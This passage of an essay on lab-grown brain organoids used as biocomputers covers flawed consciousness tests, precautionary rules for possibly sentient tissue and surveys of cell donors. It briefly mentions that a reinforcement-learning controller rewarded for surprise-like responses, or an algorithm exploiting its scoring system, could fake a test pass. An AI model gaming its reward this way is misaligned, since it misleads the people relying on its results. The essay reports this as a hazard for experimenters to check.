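With the same invented numbers, 20 conscious devices and 7,920 unconscious ones fail, so the chance that a failing device is conscious drops from 1 percent to about 0.25 percent. A fail is reassuring only if conscious tissue usually passes. If it passed just 30 percent of the time, a fail would lower the chance only to about 0.9 percent. Distracted people fail the global test while fully conscious, and an organoid might fail because the electrodes missed the relevant cells. Someone who accepts a local theory would not expect conscious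 tissue to pass, because local theories don't require global processing for consciousness.

Neither result would be strong evidence for or against sentience. An organoid could register a missing pulse without minding it, and tissue that can't follow a sequence might still be able to feel something unpleasant. For people who base moral status on sentience, these tests measure the wrong property, though a convincing pass would at least make sentience more likely.

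### When the computer does the work

A biocomputer could also pass because of its software. In a sequence test, a classification program could do all the learning, as in the Braille experiment. If engineers trained the program to tell common sequences from rare ones, it might succeed simply because AAAAB and AAAAA involve different electrodes.

A less obvious problem is that a controller that adjusts the stimulation can produce what looks like a global effect even when the rule is stored only in the software. Suppose the example device's computer saves energy by weakening pulses it can predict and strengthening the rest. A pulse that broke the rule would then be stronger, so the tissue would respond more strongly to it. A reinforcement-learning coach like the one in the pole-balancing experiment could produce a similar result without anyone intending it, if it were rewarded for responses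 that looked like surprise.

Searching through many settings can also produce a false pass. Hi-News.ru's *Выращенный в лаборатории мозг читает Брайль и управляет роботом-собакой* reports that Cortical Labs and Honda tried about 1,300 configurations in an experiment with living neurons, and that 12 showed consistent signs of learning over several attempts. That may be sensible engineering, but if a company tried 1,300 versions of a consciousness test, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, about 65 would give a pass by chance. The company would need to repeat every passing version on fresh tissue.

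Researchers can check for most of these problems. They can fix the pulses in advance, switch off anything that adapts, and analyze the raw spikes with a method they chose before the experiment. They can also run the same software on an empty electrode array, as Kagan's team did with Pong, and on tissue treated with a drug that blocks lasting changes between neurons. If the global effect persists without tissue, or in tissue that can't learn, the neurons did not pass the test by learning the rule.

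If the effect disappears when the adaptive software is off, the tissue has failed the test, but some people would say that the combined system has passed. On a purely computational account like Dehaene and Naccache's, it should not matter whether cells or software hold the memory, so the hybrid or even the software could be the candidate for consciousness. In their 2026 commentary on research at the AI company Anthropic, they nevertheless urge caution in comparing a digital system with a human mind, partly because the system has no body and no enduring memory of past events. Integrated information theorists would say the software contributes little, because they think conventional computer hardware has very little integration, whatever program it runs. The company would therefore have to state which parts of the device it had tested, because a certificate for the tissue alone would not cover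 the whole machine that its customers rent.

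## Decision rules for acting before the facts are known

The company that rents out the example device has to decide how to train, store and dispose of it, although no test can show whether the device feels anything. The company can't avoid the decision by waiting for better tests, because the device keeps running in the meantime.

Most proposals for organoids start from the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm can justify protection before anyone has proven it. *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status* (Żuradzki 2021) distinguishes versions of the principle that select between policies, set the standard of evidence for public decisions, or constrain how officials make decisions in general. The principle can also apply to either factual or moral uncertainty. The proposals below differ mainly in how much evidence they require before precautions begin.

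### Three tiers of organoid

In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, Koplin and Savulescu sort organoids by the stage of human brain development they resemble. They cite estimates that consciousness begins at about 25 weeks of gestation and pain at about 30, but they think the evidence is too uncertain to rule out 20 weeks.

| Tier | Example | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Not plausibly conscious | Tissue less developed than a fetal brain at 20 weeks | Existing rules for stem cells and human tissue |
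| Possibly conscious | Tissue equivalent to 20 weeks or more | Six further conditions |
| Possibly capable of advanced thought | Mature organoids that interact with an environment | The six conditions, plus screening and care for any special needs |

The six conditions for possibly conscious organoids are that:

- the expected benefits justify the costs, including harm to the organoids;
- no material without sentience would serve the purpose;
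- researchers use as few organoids as they can;
- the organoids have no more capacity for suffering than the research needs;
- the experiment keeps suffering to a minimum;
- nobody inflicts severe long-term suffering except for a critically important purpose.

These conditions come from the ethics of animal research and are fairly permissive. Koplin and Savulescu argue that absolute prohibitions on harm protect only persons, and that a conscious organoid would probably not be one. They suggest anesthetizing organoids that might feel pain, or editing their genes so that they can't have unpleasant experiences. An organoid in the top tier might also need a stimulating environment or company.

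The example device is hard to place in these tiers because a regulator could put it on either side of the line by choosing what to compare. Computing systems typically use tissue about 100 days (14 weeks) old, which seems to put the device below the line. But *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) reports that cortical neurons grown for only two and a half months already resemble those of a fetus 19 to 24 weeks after conception. An organoid's structure, however, never comes to match a fetal brain's. The device also has a closed loop, which is a feature of the top tier.

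Birch and Browning (2021), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, think it is a mistake to base rules for organoids on highly uncertain estimates of when fetuses become sentient. Other researchers have proposed treating fetuses as potentially sentient from 12 weeks, when the first known connections from the thalamus reach the tissue beneath the developing cortex. Lowering the line for organoids to match would not resolve Birch and Browning's objection. They think researchers should look for signs of sentience in the organoids directly.

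### Assuming consciousness and asking what kind

Niikawa and colleagues would abolish the lowest tier because, according to some theories of consciousness, even very simple organoids have experiences. Under their rule, people should assume that an entity is conscious if theorists disagree about whether it is, and if treating it as unconscious would do it more harm than good. Organoids meet both conditions. A conscious organoid could suffer if people neglect its interests, while an unconscious one loses nothing by being treated as conscious.

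Assuming that an organoid is conscious makes certain evidence more useful. Niikawa and colleagues compare this to smelling vanilla from a closed box. Someone who knows that the box contains ice cream can infer the flavor, but for anyone else the smell could come from a cake. Similarly, under the assumption of consciousness, an organoid's structure, its metabolism and the stimuli it responds to are clues to what it experiences. Tissue resembling the visual cortex might experience flashes of light, and tissue resembling the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, might have simple emotions.

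None of these clues makes it more likely that the organoid is conscious at all. Readers could therefore easily mistake a report that an organoid "may have primitive visual experiences" for a discovery, even though the report assumes that the organoid is conscious.

Assuming that an organoid is conscious doesn't by itself give it moral status in Niikawa and colleagues' approach, because they set aside the view that having any experience is enough. They reserve protection for organoids whose experiences can feel good or bad, and propose seven conditions for using them. Six closely follow Koplin and Savulescu's, with an added instruction to overestimate possible harms. The seventh is to rank organoids by how sophisticated their pleasant and unpleasant experiences could be, and to use the lowest-ranked kind that suits the purpose. But Niikawa and colleagues admit that existing organoids might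 have primitive feelings and that nobody can yet identify the ones that do. Their approach therefore replaces the question of whether an organoid is conscious with the narrower question of whether any of its experience feels bad, which is still unanswered.

Niikawa and colleagues also allow people to drop the assumption if it does great damage to human well-being and most theories predict that the entity is not conscious. In their example, if most theories implied that only living things can be conscious, people could keep using a very capable caregiving robot even though they had first assumed it might suffer. They could not drop the assumption for macaques, which are conscious according to most theories.

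Counting theories is a crude way to judge how likely consciousness is, since a theory with four published variants could be counted four times. Still, the rule gives a fairly clear result for the example device. Most theories probably predict that it isn't conscious, but ending its rental would do little damage to human well-being, so the company would have to keep the assumption.

### Sentience candidates and the brainstem rule

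Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, requires more evidence before precautions begin. A system is a sentience candidate if the available evidence meets two conditions:

1. It implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore.
2. It is rich enough for people to identify what might harm the system and to design and assess precautions.

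Birch considers it reckless or negligent to make decisions that risk causing a sentience candidate to suffer without asking which precautions would be proportionate. He expects reasonable people to disagree about the answer, but thinks they should still reach a decision.

He decides which possibilities are realistic by looking at what scientists can agree on despite their rival theories. The views he accepts range from those on which sentience requires brain mechanisms found only in primates to those on which mechanisms in the midbrain, or something comparable in an insect, are enough. He excludes theories on which sentience requires language, because people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often describe afterward what they experienced. He also excludes theories on which a spinal cord could feel something by itself, and the full version of integrated information theory,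 which he says implies that even kidney organoids are conscious.

Birch thinks current cortical organoids are not sentience candidates because they have no working brainstem. Theorists disagree about whether the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, produces feeling or only helps keep the cortex awake, but all agree that a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working feels nothing. Under the brainstem rule, which Birch derives from this agreement, a neural organoid is a sentience candidate if it develops, or connects to, a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles.

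An artificial substitute for the brainstem would also count. The example device has no brainstem tissue, but its computer already controls when the cortical tissue is stimulated. Suppose the company's engineers found that the organoids lasted longer when the software alternated them between wake-like and sleep-like activity. If that software regulated arousal as a brainstem does, this change to the maintenance schedule would make the device a candidate without adding any tissue.

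The brainstem rule describes one way for an organoid to become a candidate and does not rule out others. In their 2021 commentary, Birch and Browning proposed a lower threshold, with precautions required whenever an organoid contains structures that are sufficient for consciousness according to at least one serious theory. They mention a discernible thalamus as one possible warning sign. Pașca's pain assembloid includes tissue that models the thalamus, so it might trigger precautions under the 2021 proposal even though it does not satisfy the brainstem rule.

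Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, adds a middle category, the "investigation priority". This category seems to fit the example device best, because the device is close enough to being a sentience candidate that engineers could make it one by accident.

### Caution on the makers' own theory

Milford and colleagues base their argument for precaution on the free energy principle, the theory that Kagan's team used to design DishBrain. They reason that if the principle can explain how the neurons learned, it is fair to ask what it implies about consciousness. Karl Friston, who developed the principle, and the neuroscientist Mark Solms have used it to explain feeling, which they connect, roughly, to how well a system keeps uncertainty under control. Kagan's team deliberately raised uncertainty by sending random pulses after every miss. Milford and colleagues think a refined successor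 to DishBrain very possibly could have conscious experiences, and that its makers might then create artificial suffering, though they do not claim that DishBrain itself suffered.

In a separate exchange, Kagan's team had argued against precaution. They said that integrated information theory gave no evidence of consciousness in current organoids, and that a ban could itself be unethical because it would prevent benefits. Milford and colleagues answer that a team committed to the free energy principle was wrong to consult integrated information theory.

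The reply is effective against Kagan's team, but it supports less caution than it appears to. Solms, like some other theorists, locates feeling in the midbrain, but DishBrain was a layer of cortical cells. The argument works only if the abstract principle can produce feeling without the midbrain structures that Solms thinks implement that principle in animals.

### The cost of the opposite mistake

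All these proposals are designed to prevent under-attribution (denying moral status to an entity that has it). Żuradzki complains that many writers on organoids consider only this error and ignore over-attribution (granting moral status to an entity that lacks it). He sets out four possible outcomes, using "higher status" for a status similar to a human's, or at least above that of the animals on which people permit such research.

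| Decision | The organoids have higher status | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Permit the research | Under-attribution: serious harm to the organoids, with expected benefits for society | No harm, with the expected benefits |
| Ban the research | No harm, but no benefits | Over-attribution: no harm prevented, and the benefits lost |

Anyone who favors a ban when there is only a slight chance of under-attribution has to explain why that mistake is so much worse than over-attribution. Koplin and Savulescu say underestimating an organoid's abilities would be worse than overestimating them, "all else being equal", but all else is rarely equal if overestimating them delays a treatment. Niikawa and colleagues count only harm to the organoid when they decide whether to assume consciousness, and consider everyone else when they decide whether to withdraw the assumption. They therefore count the harm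 of over-attribution only at the later stage, and only if it is large.

For simplicity, Żuradzki leaves out the option of permitting research with limits. His criticism is strongest against bans. When a precaution imposes little burden, wrongly treating an organoid as sentient is a minor mistake, which is a reason to consider the burden of a precaution as well as the likelihood of sentience.

### The expected-value rule

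A simple formula brings the two mistakes together. Let *p* be the probability that the example device is sentient, *C* the cost of protecting it, and *H* the harm that protection would prevent if it is sentient. Protection costs *C* whether or not the device is sentient. Without protection, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. Protection is therefore worth its cost when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *H*.

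Suppose, using invented figures, that protecting the device costs the company 10 units and would prevent 1,000 units of harm if the device is sentient. The company should then protect it if the probability of sentience is above 10 / 1,000, or 1 percent. At 5 percent, the expected harm is 50 units, which justifies protection. At 0.2 percent, the expected harm is 2 units, and protection costs more than it is worth.

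The threshold changes with the harm, as the next table shows for a constant cost of 10.

| Harm prevented if sentient | Threshold | Decision if the probability is 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | Do not protect |
| 1,000 | 1% | Do not protect |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | Protect |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | Protect |

The second and last rows could describe the same device. If its hundred organoids are separate subjects and each would suffer 1,000 units of harm, the total is 100,000 units. The threshold can therefore change by a factor of 100 depending on how many subjects the device contains, which is unresolved.

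The rule also shows when a test for consciousness would be worth paying for. With the invented test in the previous section, a device's chance of being conscious went from 1 percent to about 4 percent after a pass, or to 0.25 percent after a fail. Suppose the same figures applied to sentience. If the threshold were 1 percent, the company would protect the device only if it passed. If the threshold were 0.1 percent, the company would protect it whatever the result, so the test would not be worth paying for.

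All of this assumes that someone can supply a probability, but Birch says that nobody can put precise, agreed probabilities on an organoid's sentience. Suppose that experts' estimates for the example device range from 0.01 percent to 5 percent, and that none of them can show that the others are wrong. With a harm of 1,000, the expected harm is between 0.1 and 50. The burden of protection is a hundred times the expected harm at the low end and a fifth of it at the high end, so the formula can't determine whether to protect the device.

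Averaging the estimates of how likely the device is to be sentient would not help, because someone would have to decide how much weight to give each one. Starting at 50 percent because the device is either sentient or not would not help either, since the same reasoning would give a kidney organoid a 50 percent chance of being sentient.

The formula can still be useful when every defensible estimate is on the same side of the threshold, because the exact figure then doesn't matter. It can also be useful when a precaution's burden is small enough to bring the threshold below the whole range of estimates. If a measure imposed a burden of 0.05 units and would prevent the same 1,000 units of harm, the threshold would be 0.005 percent, and even the expert whose estimate was 0.01 percent would have to support it.

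Birch would have ethics boards weigh the risks in broad, qualitative terms instead. That is more honest than inventing precise numbers, but a board that approves an experiment has still, in effect, decided that the risk is small enough. It should be able to say roughly how small it thinks the risk is.

### Spreading credence over several criteria

The formula so far assumes that sentience is the only property that matters. Someone unsure of that can divide their confidence, or credence, among several criteria and add up the expected harm under each. For instance, a member of an ethics committee might hold the following views about the example device.

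| Criterion for moral status | Credence in the criterion | Chance that the device meets it | Expected harm if meeting any criterion means 1,000 units of harm | Expected harm if experience without feeling means only 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience only | 60% | 0.8% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Any consciousness | 25% | 3% | 7.5 | 2.55 |
| Desires about the future | 15% | 0.2% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 100% | | 12.6 | 7.65 |

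If the member were certain that only sentience mattered, the expected harm would be 0.8 percent of 1,000, or 8, which is less than the burden of 10. Including the other criteria raises the expected harm to 12.6, so the member should vote for protection, even though most of the increase comes from a view the member thinks is probably false.

The fourth column, however, treats harm to a being that experiences only colors as just as bad as harm to one in pain. The last column instead splits the 3 percent chance that the device is conscious into a 0.8 percent chance that it can also suffer, where harm still counts as 1,000 units, and a 2.2 percent chance that it is conscious but cannot suffer, where harm counts as 100. The total drops to 7.65, which reverses the decision.

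No experiment could show whether 100 is the right figure. It weighs a harm under one moral theory against a different harm under another, and philosophers who study moral uncertainty disagree about whether such comparisons are possible. The table can still show committee members where they disagree. Two members could find, for example, that they agree about the neuroscience and differ only about how much bare experience matters.

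### Patients who might go without

McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, argues that treating human disease justifies the risk of making organoids suffer. He says researchers face an awkward choice. They could deliberately try to create consciousness to find out what produces it, which would mean making some organoids that can suffer so that later ones need not. Or they could carry on with medical research without knowing whether they are causing suffering.

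McKeown prefers the second course and would not require researchers to stop if consciousness appeared, because he expects the most useful models of brain disorders to be elaborate assembloids and thinks some studies may need to put the tissue under stress. He concedes that this position puts human welfare first and could be criticized as speciesism, the unjustified favoring of one's own species.

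Birch and Browning reply that the same argument could be made against regulating animal research, where people usually find it unpersuasive. A licensing system allows research if researchers show that the benefits outweigh the harms and that a simpler model wouldn't do. Birch also warns against being so cautious that scientists go back to using mice, which are certainly sentient.

McKeown's argument shows that protection can seriously set back medicine, but his rejection of deliberate research into consciousness seems too hasty. Even if some medical studies need tissue that can suffer, knowing what produces suffering would let every other study avoid it. His argument also does little to help the owner of the example device, because no patient is waiting for the device to master a control task. A restriction would mainly cost the company its rental income.

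### Tiny probabilities and very large harms

A well-known defect of the expected-value rule is that it can require almost any sacrifice to avoid a very unlikely disaster, if the imagined disaster is large enough, such as millions of copies of the device in endless agony. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion units of harm gives an expected harm of 1,000 units, a hundred times the cost of protecting the example device.

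Birch would keep remote possibilities out of practical decisions unless there is evidence for them. He says there are too many theories with a very small chance of being true, and their implications are so diverse that they would derail any discussion. One such theory might imply that the tissue suffers during stimulation, and another that it suffers whenever stimulation stops. Some remote possibilities also favor research on the device, since it might lead by some unlikely path to a cure for dementia.

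The drawback of this answer is that it imposes a sharp boundary on a matter of degree. A theory just short of Birch's standard is ignored, while one just above it can trigger a ban. Birch accepts that where to put the boundary is partly a value judgment. The drawback is tolerable if people revisit the boundary as evidence comes in, and he expects the range of serious theories to change.

### Panpsychism

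Panpsychists believe that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, present in some form even in the smallest particles. If precaution means respecting every theory that serious philosophers defend, it might seem to require protecting bacteria, or the metal in an organoid computer's electrodes.

Niikawa and colleagues count panpsychism among the theories to consider, and they offer three replies. First, their rule is for settling ethical worries that people already have, and nobody has such worries about particles. Second, they know of no panpsychist who explicitly claims that particles can feel pleasure or pain, so assuming that particles are conscious would not give them a claim to protection. Third, if the rule did require protecting everything, the burden would be a reason to drop it.

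The second reply is the strongest because it doesn't depend on what people worry about or find convenient. The first would have excused past indifference to animal suffering. The third allows exceptions when following the rule is too burdensome, which returns the discussion to weighing burdens against harms.

Panpsychism also does little to distinguish the example device from other things. If the nutrient fluid has some form of experience too, the neurons' experience is not a special reason to protect them. A panpsychist who wanted to protect the device would have to argue that its organization gives it feelings the fluid lacks, and would then need much the same evidence as everyone else.

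### Nearer problems

Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026) think the debate over moral status gets too much attention. In *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, they grade the risks of combining organoids with AI by the evidence for each. Contaminated cell lines, variation between batches, biased data and doctors who rely too much on software are "observed" in related fields. An algorithm that learns to exploit its scoring system in a closed loop is "plausible". Consciousness is only "possible", meaning that there is no evidence for or against it. They worry that premature rules could block useful technologies and divert attention from clearly sentient animals, which need it more.

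They also point to brain tissue that surgeons remove from humans and animals and scientists keep alive for study. Such tissue can be larger than an organoid, with a mature structure and perhaps traces of memories, yet people generally regard it as neither conscious nor deserving of moral status. Anyone who worries about today's organoids should explain why they don't worry more about surgical samples. One possible explanation is that samples usually stay in the dish briefly and perform no task, but this would justify concern only about organoids in closed loops.

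The comparison is a good reason to think that current organoids do not feel anything. The claim about attention is less convincing, because a rule against adding brainstem tissue to a rented device would take very little time, even if some of the effort spent on consciousness might have gone into data security instead. Harris and colleagues object to exaggeration, some of which came from the makers, and report that DishBrain's lead author has since told Nature, "I wouldn't use the word sentient going forward."

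Harris and colleagues concede that the concern would warrant action if several indicators of morally relevant capacities appeared together, and they want speculative work to specify early warning signs, which is close to what Birch is trying to do. The remaining disagreement is largely about timing. Harris and colleagues want evidence before rules, while Birch and Browning want the rules ready in advance because regulation changes more slowly than the science.

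### The practical options

Birch's book *The edge of sentience* acknowledges that it is often unclear what erring on the side of caution should mean in practice. For the example device, it could mean any of the following.

| Measure | Evidence it needs | Likely effect on the example device |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or moratorium | Good reason to consider a defined type of device a sentience candidate | Ends the rental, if the definition covers it |
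| Limit on size | A link between the number of cells and sentience | Caps the number of organoids |
| Limit on brain region | Knowledge of which regions sentience needs, and checks on what has grown | Keeps out brainstem and pain-pathway tissue |
| Monitoring with a stopping rule | A warning sign with a tolerable error rate, and a limit set in advance | Training stops if the sign appears |
| Anesthesia | Proof that the drug prevents suffering in this kind of tissue | Possible during harmful procedures, but probably not during training |
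| Silencing | Recordings that show neural activity has stopped | Suitable for storage and disposal |
| Not building it | Unresolved doubt about its status, and an adequate alternative | The company uses ordinary hardware |

Birch takes bans seriously but wants them aimed at particular types of organoid. He compares them to the legal limit on keeping human embryos in the laboratory, 14 days in the UK, which prevents scientists from learning some things but leaves them plenty of other research to do. Lawmakers can impose a ban without knowing precisely how likely an organoid is to be conscious, but they need a workable definition of what is banned. If they prohibited "conscious organoids", nobody could tell whether a given laboratory was breaking the law. A ban on organoids with sleep-wake cycles would be much easier to enforce.

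Limiting size is easier still, since technicians can estimate the number of cells, but there is little evidence that size determines sentience. Birch considers bees sentience candidates, and they have around a million neurons. The human cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet people born without a cerebellum can develop normally apart from problems with movement. A cap of a million neurons would prohibit the example device but permit a small assembloid with a working brainstem.

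Limits on which brain regions organoids may contain are better supported, because most serious theories give the brainstem some essential role. But the organoids need regular inspection, since they can grow unintended tissue, such as the brainstem tissue in Kathuria's organoids. Birch cites a study in which brain organoids spontaneously grew the precursors of eyes.

Monitoring suits a device that changes as it runs. The company could record the tissue's activity continuously and stop training if it began to alternate between sleep-like and wake-like states without instructions from the software. It would have to set the threshold for stopping beforehand, because a company with paying customers will be tempted to explain away an inconvenient reading. The rule should also specify what happens to the tissue after training stops. Throwing it away could harm the subject the rule is meant to protect,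 so it would be safer to silence the tissue and call in outside experts.

Anesthesia would be difficult to verify in an organoid, although it sounds like the most humane measure. Doctors know anesthetics work in people largely because patients wake up and say they felt nothing. The drugs may act partly on structures that an organoid lacks, so a dose that works in a patient might not change the tissue's experience, if it has any. An anesthetized device would probably also learn poorly.

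Silencing is easier to check. Some drugs stop neurons from firing altogether, and the electrodes can confirm this for the neurons within their reach. On nearly every theory that ties consciousness to brain activity, silent tissue would feel nothing. Silencing the tissue before disposal would cost the company very little. By the expected-value rule, that could be worthwhile even if the probability of sentience were tiny, though it would prevent only the suffering that disposal might cause.

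Not building the device avoids most of these difficulties, but what is lost depends on whether something else could do the job. An organoid model of a human brain disease may have no good substitute, whereas an ordinary chip can perform a control task. So if the example device might be conscious, it fails Koplin and Savulescu's condition that no material without sentience would serve the purpose. The company could answer that its purpose is to study how living tissue computes, which a chip cannot show. That would be a reason to run a few devices in a laboratory, but not to rent out hundreds of them for work that a chip does better.

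## Surveys and consent studies: what cell donors and the public think

The precautions discussed so far protect the tissue but place some burden on companies, researchers and patients. The people whose cells became the tissue also have an interest in what happens to it. Someone donated the skin or blood used to grow the example device's organoids, probably to help medical research and possibly years before the company existed.

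Researchers in Europe, Japan and the United States have asked donors and the public about brain organoids. Their studies can show what people will accept and which uses surprise them, but not whether an organoid feels anything.

### Broad consent

Biobanks, which store donated samples and send them to researchers, often ask for broad consent. A donor agrees once to a wide range of future uses and does not learn about the particular projects. Under project-specific consent, researchers explain one study and ask permission for it. Under dynamic consent, donors follow the use of their samples online and can change their permissions.

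Broad consent suits the way laboratories work, because a line of stem cells can supply research indefinitely and the people who collect the cells are often not the ones who create the line or grow the organoids. In *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research*, Cohn, Doerr and colleagues (2025) explain that laboratories in the United States typically remove donors' identities soon after collection. Most later work then doesn't count as research on human subjects, so researchers don't have to tell the donors about it, and they usually lack the contact details to do so.

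The main objection is that some donors would have refused if they had known about a particular use. *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* (Kataoka, Koike and Sawai, 2025) examines whether brain organoids are such a "controversial use".

### Approving of research and giving cells for it

Researchers surveyed 326 people in Japan through a crowdsourcing site in December 2022. Since 91 percent had never heard of brain organoids, they first read a short briefing. Before the question on broad consent, participants also read that researchers at some institutions decide how to use donated cells and might make brain organoids from them. Asked whether they would donate to such an institution, 15 percent said yes, 36 percent said no, 37 percent said it would depend and 13 percent did not know. Of the 74 people who explained a refusal, 34 wanted to know the nature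 and purpose of the research, and 19 did not want to leave the decision to researchers.

Kataoka and colleagues tentatively conclude that brain organoid research is a controversial use in Japan. But they had no comparison group that answered the question without hearing about organoids. They also cite another Japanese survey in which only 23.9 percent preferred broad consent for biobank research in general, so many of the 36 percent may dislike broad consent whatever the cells become.

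An earlier question in the survey asked about donating for brain organoid research after a detailed explanation of the study. Twelve percent were willing outright, 64 percent said it would depend on the purpose, and 24 percent (78 people) refused. But when the next question listed six purposes, only 34 people rejected them all, so at least 44 of the 78 apparently accepted at least one. People who refuse to donate when no purpose is named may agree when one is.

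In *Japanese attitudes toward human brain organoid research*, Sawai, Koike and Kataoka (2026) report that 94 percent of the same respondents agreed with using brain organoids for basic research, and 96 or 97 percent with using them to study disease or develop treatments and drugs. But only 42 percent would give their own cells for basic research, compared with 61 to 70 percent for medical purposes. At least half the sample therefore approved of basic research on brain organoids without offering cells for it, so laboratories cannot treat public support as a substitute for consent.

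Other studies are smaller but let people explain their views at length. Kataoka and colleagues summarize three sets of interviews, and *Public perceptions and expectations* (Ravn, Sørensen and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops in three countries.

| Participants | Method | Main finding on consent |
|---|---|---|
| 28 people in the Netherlands | Interviews about brain organoids | Generally keen to donate, but wanted to know the purpose |
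| 60 people in the United States | Interviews about organoids of all kinds | Wanted transparent consent, and were most cautious about brain organoids |
| 67 people, mostly in the United States, who had given cells for brain organoid research or were guardians of someone who had | Interviews about consent | All accepted broad consent if the research served medical purposes |
| 51 people in Italy, Greece and Denmark | Workshops about organoids of all kinds | Only 7 chose broad consent without limits |

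The results in the last two rows differ partly because the 67 interviewees came from families that had already agreed to donate. The results are also more compatible than they look, because a restriction to medical purposes is itself a limit. Someone could accept broad consent for medicine and reject it for everything else.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' 2026 report, *Neural organoids Ethical and governance considerations*, says that nobody has yet done public engagement work on neural organoids in the UK, and recommends starting. It cites a 2017 public dialogue on human tissue in general, in which some participants thought that systems such as dynamic consent, with their frequent requests for permission, could put them off taking part.

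### Where donors and experts disagree

Cohn and colleagues gave the same survey to 11 experts and to a panel of seven people who had taken part in brain organoid research or cared for a child with a brain condition. Both groups agreed that consent forms should describe brain organoids when researchers plan to make them, and should explain when cells will be shared and what happens if a donor withdraws.

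The panel and the experts disagreed about how much control donors should have. All seven panel members wanted consent forms to let people opt out of particular uses, such as transplantation into animals. The experts were divided, and some worried that restrictions would make cells less useful and that a ticked box is a poor guide to someone's values. The panel also favored an expiry date for consent, especially for children, who could then decide for themselves at 18. Some experts replied that laboratories would lose touch with people who move often for financial reasons, and that research would represent those people even less than it does now.

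A group of seven people who had met regularly for over three years is not a representative sample of the public, but their views are informed. That makes it harder to dismiss the wish for control as a misunderstanding that better explanations would clear up.

### What people fear the tissue might feel

Sawai and colleagues asked participants how concerned they were about nine possible problems. Unanticipated risks concerned 95 percent, and cloning of the donor and commercialization each concerned 84 percent. Consciousness came fourth, at 75 percent, while only 28 percent were concerned about researchers playing God. Unanticipated risks probably came first partly because the category is so vague that few people would say it did not concern them.

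Eighty percent of respondents also said they would worry if an organoid were capable of advanced thinking, 78 percent if it could feel pain, 68 percent if it had senses such as sight, and 62 percent if it could feel pleasure. The worry about pleasure suggests that people care about more than preventing suffering. Sawai and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 357 English speakers judged what people may do to various imaginary organoids. Their answers depended on whether the organoid could see and whether it could feel pain.

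Many people may therefore not share the view that only sentience matters, though some might have assumed that an organoid that could see could also suffer. An ethics committee that considers only pain may be leaving out something the public cares about. But a view about moral status is not true just because it is popular.

Participants' level of concern does not show what organoids experience. The questionnaire told them that many scientists think present organoids have no consciousness, and that future ones could become closer to a human brain, so their answers were partly reactions to that information. Participants who did better on a comprehension test were slightly more worried about advanced thinking. The correlation was 0.218, so test scores accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in worry.

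Expert agreement has a similar limitation. *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* (Prabhune, 2025) reports that all the panelists in one session at a November 2025 meeting in Asilomar, California, agreed that organoids are not conscious. They relied on definitions of consciousness that involve forming and keeping memories. They are probably right about present organoids, but severe amnesia shows that a being can suffer without keeping memories.

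Some fears are more about the donor than the organoid. The sociologist John Evans surveyed 2,095 Americans and interviewed 35, and found that people see a special connection between an organoid and the person whose cells it came from. He told the Asilomar meeting that many people think human tissue stays connected to the donor, so they may worry that an organoid shares the donor's thoughts.

Scientists reject that idea, but Kataoka and colleagues argue that researchers must respect even unfounded objections when they ask for someone's cells. This seems right, because nobody needs a good reason to refuse a donation. Researchers may correct a mistaken belief before asking, as long as they then accept the answer.

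### Companies and computers

People generally distrust commercial use more than medical research, but they don't reject companies outright. De Groot, van Daal and colleagues (2025) held four focus groups with 19 Dutch patients for *The ethics and economics of organoid commercialization*. Ten patients with cystic fibrosis considered intestinal organoids, and nine with epilepsy, Parkinson's or Huntington's disease considered brain organoids.

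The patients accepted that companies provide money and expertise needed for drug development and may profit in return. They were more comfortable when a university led the work. They trusted a commercial biobank least, and feared losing control once a company could copy, resell or export the organoids. Most did not want payment, but thought it fairer if a biobank was selling the tissue, and some suggested that donors could become stakeholders in the business. Several had not realized that they had already consented to commercial use of their cells.

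De Groot and colleagues expected people to be more sensitive about commerce when the brain was involved, but the two kinds of group gave very similar answers. With 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a difference, but it suggests that much of the unease is about companies and would apply to any tissue. Participants in the workshops run by Ravn and colleagues were similarly uneasy about excessive commercialization, but most regarded donated cells as an unpaid gift. By the end of the discussions, 31 of the 51 thought hospitals, research institutions or biobanks were the rightful owners, up from 18 at the start.

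These studies provide only indirect evidence about biocomputers. The focus groups discussed drug development, and none of the six purposes in the Japanese survey was computing. The patients tolerated companies mainly because they bring medicines to market, and that reason does not apply to a company that rents out the example device for a control task.

In July 2026, researchers who are themselves developing biocomputers addressed the gap in a comment in the journal Nature. According to Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate*, they argue that most of the cells come from volunteers who gave them for medical or biological studies, and that many probably expected to help find treatments. Existing consent procedures do not clearly say that the cells could end up in a computer, perhaps a commercial one. Consent to biomedical research may therefore not extend to biocomputing.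 The comment proposes three ways to obtain cells, in order of preference:

1. Researchers create new cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing.
2. If that is impossible, they ask earlier donors to renew their consent.
3. Only if neither is feasible does an independent ethics committee decide whether they may use existing cells.

The interviews with the 67 donors and guardians support the argument, because even this very favorable group tied its approval to medical purposes. Some biocomputing is also basic research into how neurons process information, and a company could cite this in its defense, but people in Japan were least willing to give cells for basic research.

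Renewed consent will often be impossible if nobody can identify the donor. Cohn and colleagues and their donor panel wanted to avoid a general requirement to ask past donors again, because it would hold up important research. That concern is much weaker for biocomputers. Medical researchers may need cells from many people with a particular disease, whereas a computing company could presumably build all its devices from one healthy volunteer's cells. Creating a cell line is slow and expensive, but the company would have to do it only once.

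A commercial company should therefore nearly always be able to take the first option. If it asks a committee to approve the use of old cells instead, it should have to explain why it could not find a new donor. Committee approval also would not give donors the explanation that many of those who refused in Japan wanted.

### What a donor's permission covers

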